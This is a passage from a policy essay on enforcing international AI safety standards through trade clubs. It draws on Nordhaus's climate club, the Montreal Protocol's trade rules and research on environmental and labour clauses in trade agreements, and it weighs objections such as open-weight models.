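3. The organisation checks that the law exists and that the regulator can enforce it, then certifies the country.
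4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to export chips and models to those countries.

The closest precedents are in aviation, shipping and finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, judges countries on 11 outcomes as well as on their laws, and publishes lists of those that perform poorly. An AI body could likewise ask how many dangerous models a regulator had stopped. Certifying countries would also keep foreign inspectors away from leading laboratories' trade secrets, making the scheme more acceptable to the laboratories' home governments. However, the AI body may not know enough about the newest models to set good standards for them.

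Trager and colleagues also suggest a stronger version, in which a country must write the trade restrictions into law before it can be certified. Normally, governments have to find the political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, and each hopes that another will do it. Under this rule, punishment happens by default, and a government that wants to be lenient has to change its law and risk losing its own certification. But if a large market left, others might follow, and the agreement could fall back to the weaker version or collapse.

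Later proposals keep the idea of conditional access but change what members withhold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would allow exports of the most advanced chips only to countries that an international agency had found to comply with its safeguards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines export controls on non-members with sanctions against anyone who tries to build superintelligence. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that chip controls are unlikely to last, because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. It proposes that democracies impose "digital border measures" against uncertified AI agents. Governments have adopted none of these schemes.

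A worldwide body would need the United States and China to agree on what safe AI is. Trager and colleagues therefore allow for a smaller group of aligned countries to start by setting stricter standards for themselves through regional bodies or trade agreements. The group would need to persuade outsiders to join, a problem economists have studied mostly in relation to the climate.

### Nordhaus's climate club

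A government deciding how much to spend on cutting emissions mainly counts the harm to its own country. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does *γ* dollars of harm worldwide, and a country with a share *θ* of world output suffers the same share of that harm. Acting alone, the country will set a carbon price of *θγ*. With ten equal countries and US$25 of harm per tonne, each would charge US$2.50, a tenth of the efficient price.

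Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, analysed a way to close that gap, in which club members adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In one calculation, all the other rich countries have joined at a carbon price of US$25 a tonne and the United States is deciding whether to follow. The figures are gains or losses to the United States in billions of dollars a year.

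| Tariff on non-members | If it joins | If it stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without the tariff, the United States does better by letting other countries cut emissions. The tariff makes staying out cost exporters more than the climate policy would.

In a simulation with 15 regions, none joined a club that had no tariff. At a carbon price of US$25 a tonne, a tariff of 2 per cent or more brought in every region. At US$50, a 5 per cent tariff achieved over 90 per cent of the possible gains. But at US$100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region, because cutting emissions was so expensive that many preferred to pay the penalty.

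That last result matters most for AI. A modest penalty might persuade a country to require a US$200,000 test of medical software, but it would not persuade a leading AI power to stop training more capable models if its government thought its economy and armed forces depended on them. This is a good reason for the proposal to prevent superintelligence to rely on stronger measures than tariffs.

Nordhaus also found that penalising countries with a duty on the carbon in each imported product does little to make them join, because much of a country's pollution comes from producing things it does not export. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity. Similarly, a ban on untested AI products would put little pressure on Cambodia, which exports few of them, even though fraudsters could operate from there. A tariff on all Cambodian goods would put more pressure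 on the country, but it would hurt garment workers because Cambodia lacks an AI regulator, and it would be much harder to defend under WTO law.

The model leaves out some of the likely resistance because it assumes that governments first amend trade law to permit the penalty and forbid retaliation. Bourany (2024) examines retaliation in a later climate model with a much higher tariff of 50 per cent on non-members. Nordhaus presents the club as an extended example, not a proposed treaty, and warns that it would endanger an open trading system that took decades to negotiate.

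Carbon emissions do the same damage wherever they occur, but only some AI harms cross borders, such as fraud and attacks on foreign computers. A club of countries would add most against these harms, because governments already have a reason to test medical programs that could injure their own patients.

### The ban on trading ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best real example of such a club. It phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. *Article 4*, the treaty's trade rules as published by the UN Environment Programme, required members to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members starting in 1990. Members later stopped exporting those chemicals to non-members, and stopped importing non-members' products that contained them, such as refrigerators and air conditioners.

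South Korea shows how the threat worked. According to a 1997 OECD review, the country made 36 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported US$13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and its factories used such chemicals to clean circuit boards. The treaty allowed members to consider banning goods made with the chemicals, even if none remained in the finished product, and South Korea joined in 1992.

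A year later, the treaty's technical panel advised against that ban. Inspectors could not tell whether a manufacturer had cleaned a circuit board with CFCs, and where traces remained, finding them would have cost far more than it was worth. The threat had helped persuade South Korea before anyone established that members could not enforce the ban.

A ban on goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries would face the same difficulty. A customs officer can find a CFC in a refrigerator's cooling system, but a chip designed with an untested model looks like any other chip. Members could check AI that a product visibly contains, such as the software in a scanner, and AI services sold under a company's name. If they limited the ban to those, they would lose much of the wider ban's leverage.

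Trade threats were also not enough to persuade every country. India and China said they would join only if richer members helped to pay. The resulting fund began with US$160 million for 1991–93, plus US$80 million to cover the two countries. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply. The OECD thinks the effects of the fund and the trade rules cannot be separated, but it gives a plausible account in which the money brought in India and China, leaving so few markets outside the treaty that almost every other country had reason to join.

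The ozone treaty had advantages that an AI club would lack. Scientists could rate each chemical by the damage it did, and companies found cheaper substitutes than they had expected. Countries also gained no military advantage by staying outside the treaty.

### When a state joins

Leaving aside the benefits of safer AI at home, a state gains by joining if

*C* < *r* × *s* × *X*

where *C* is the yearly cost of complying, *X* is the value of the state's exports, *s* is the share that goes to club members and *r* is the fraction of those sales' value that it loses to the penalty. In an invented case, a country exports US$10 billion of goods a year and would spend US$200 million a year on AI laboratories, inspectors and delayed products. The penalty costs it 4 per cent of its sales to members. It joins if members buy more than half its exports.

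| Situation | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members buy 60% of its exports | US$200 million | US$240 million | Joins |
| Members buy 40% | US$200 million | US$160 million | Stays out |
| Members buy 40% and pay US$50 million of its costs | US$150 million | US$160 million | Joins |
| Members buy 60%, with an even chance that they drop the penalty | US$200 million | US$120 million on average | Stays out |
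| Members buy 60%, and a rival club buys the rest and penalises members at the same rate | US$360 million | US$240 million | Stays out |

The first three rows show why a club can grow quickly or not at all. Each new member makes staying outside more expensive for others, so a small subsidy to an early joiner can do more to expand the club than a higher tariff.

Retaliation explains the fourth row. If the country responds with tariffs on members' aircraft and soybeans, exporters in those members will press their governments to drop the penalty. The country may stay out if it expects the exporters to succeed, even though its tariffs also raise prices for its consumers.

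A rival club would probably do the most damage. The hypothetical country sells the other 40 per cent of its exports to the rival's members, so joining the safety club would cost it US$160 million in new penalties on top of the cost of compliance. China could lead such a rival without opposing AI safety, for example by setting its own tests and refusing to recognise Western ones. Southeast Asian countries would be the most exposed because they sell to both the United States and China. Most of the problem would disappear if the two clubs recognised each other's tests where they covered the same dangers.

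The table assumes that members comply honestly. In the first situation, the country might instead spend US$20 million on an agency that issues certificates without testing anything, and save US$180 million. If it has to pay the US$240 million penalty when caught, cheating is cheaper unless the yearly chance of being caught exceeds 75 per cent. Tripling the penalty for countries caught cheating would lower that threshold to 25 per cent.

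Experience with the ozone treaty suggests that cheating would be common. According to EIA (2025), a group that investigates environmental crime, illegal trade in the chemicals the treaty controls reached an estimated 10–20 per cent of legal trade, even though customs officers could open the gas cylinders. Air measurements have since given scientists evidence of new CFC production in China. No comparable measurement would reveal that a regulator had approved an AI model without testing it.

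### What environmental and labour clauses have changed

Nobody has measured whether AI clauses in trade agreements prevent harm. The nearest evidence comes from agreements with clauses on forests, chemicals or working conditions.

The most encouraging result comes from *The Effectiveness of Environmental Provisions in Regional Trade Agreements* (Abman, Lundberg and Ruta, 2021), which combined satellite data on forest loss with the contents of trade agreements that took effect between 2004 and 2014. Governments that sign clauses protecting forests may already care more about forests, which would make the clauses look more effective than they are. To reduce this problem, the study used machine learning to estimate how likely each agreement was to contain such a clause, and compared agreements that had one with similar agreements that did not. Yearly forest loss rose by 23 per cent after agreements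 without the clauses took effect. The clauses entirely offset that rise, mainly by limiting the spread of farmland.

The clauses prevented extra damage that the trade agreements would have caused, but did not reduce the forest loss that was already happening. FAO's *The State of Agricultural Commodity Markets 2022* (2022) adds that the global effect is unclear, since clearing may have moved to countries without the clauses. AI developers could also move to countries without such clauses, and more easily than farms could.

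*Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) studied trade agreement clauses that refer to the Montreal Protocol or the chemicals it controls. It followed countries from three years before to three years after signing each of 265 agreements, 44 of which had such a clause. Most countries were using less of the chemicals than the protocol allowed. For CFCs, signing an agreement without a clause narrowed the gap between a country's use and its limit by about 980 tonnes on average, while signing one with a clause widened it. Countries with more of these clauses also tended to ratify amendments to the protocol sooner.

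For most of these chemicals, whether the clause was enforceable through the trade agreement's dispute settlement made no clear difference. In the forest study, too, special procedures for environmental disputes worked no better than an agreement's general ones. However, the ozone clauses referred to a separate treaty with exact limits and deadlines, and no such treaty exists for AI. The ozone finding is therefore better evidence for agreeing on a safety standard first and linking trade to it afterwards than for unenforceable AI clauses.

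Lundberg and colleagues also found that users moved to substances with looser rules. For every 1 per cent cut in the permitted amount of one group of refrigerants, use of a then-unregulated group of strong greenhouse gases rose by about 0.2 per cent. A licensing rule for models trained with more than a set amount of computing could similarly lead developers to train just below the limit.

Labour clauses have a worse record. *Non-trade objectives in trade agreements* found no significant benefit from them, and Miravet and Martinez (2026) still call their effectiveness unclear, although more than 60 per cent of agreements signed since 2010 cover labour. Some may do harm. Using survey data from 101 developing countries, *Child Labor Standards in Regional Trade Agreements* (Abman, Lundberg and colleagues, 2023) found that agreements with a ban on child labour increased employment among 14- to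 17-year-olds and reduced school enrolment, while agreements without a ban reduced child employment and raised enrolment.

A common explanation for such results is that a ban lowers children's wages, so poor families need them to work more hours. AI rules could backfire similarly if a costly test drove approved diagnostic software out of rural clinics and staff turned to a free chatbot instead. A government can watch for this only if it measures what people use as well as what companies certify.

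### Objections to trade enforcement

The most serious objection is that anyone can download a model with public weights without going through customs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* accepts that public weights have already made much of the potential for harm widely available. Public models also catch up with closed ones quickly. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculates that on 3 December 2026 the best public model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to customers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. A club that kept an untested closed model out of its markets might therefore delay public access to similar abilities by only half a year.

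Defenders can reply that most hospitals, banks and governments buy AI from companies, and that trade rules can apply to those companies even if they build their products on public weights. Half a year is also long enough to fix many of the software flaws that a new model could exploit. But this reply does not address criminals who download the weights themselves. To prevent that harm, a club would have to influence developers before they publish, so it would need the developers' home countries, including China, as members. A club of American allies is therefore poorly suited to this danger.

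Safety is also harder to measure than a carbon price or a tonne of CFCs. A club that punishes countries for failing a bad test could push them to train models to pass it. The club would do best to begin with dangers that testers can measure, such as how often a program misses tumours or whether a model can break into a well-defended network. A certifying body could also examine whether a regulator investigates accidents and withdraws bad products. A trade penalty should not depend on a test for loss of human control until researchers have one they trust.

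Governments might use safety rules to protect their own companies, and the club's design makes this risk worse. In Nordhaus's example, the United States gains US$36.7 billion a year from trade effects if it joins the club with a 4 per cent tariff, because it can then tax imports from countries still outside it. Members who profit from outsiders have a reason to keep the entry test difficult. Public criteria, a right of appeal and equal treatment of domestic companies would help. Members could also pay the tariff revenue into a fund that helps outsiders qualify, which would remove that incentive more directly.

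Trade negotiations are also slow and secret, as the DEFA's were, and few people would want to set AI safety thresholds that way. Trager and colleagues suggest that governments agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit, and that technical experts write and update the standards afterwards. The ozone treaty worked roughly like this. Its expert panels reported on costs and substitutes, and members brought deadlines forward, for example from 2010 to 2005 for rich countries' use of the pesticide methyl bromide. Delegation makes the rules faster to change but doesn't make the process more open, so a treaty would also need to require the experts to publish drafts and take comments.

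Poorer states would pay a larger share of their income to comply and have less say over the rules. Clubs can reduce the burden. Trager and colleagues would let a country ask the international organisation to monitor its companies, so that it need not build its own laboratory. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes that developing countries with low emissions could join with a later net-zero deadline of 2055, and might face lower tariffs if they stayed out.

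Extra time to comply can also harm the countries that receive it. In 1997, during the ozone treaty's grace period, African governments complained that imports of used refrigerators were prolonging their dependence on outdated technology. Companies might likewise sell AI systems that failed members' tests to hospitals in countries that do not yet require testing. Members could prevent this by forbidding their companies to export any system that they may not sell at home. That rule would protect patients in Laos or Timor-Leste before either country had an AI regulator, and it would make the exporter pay for compliance.
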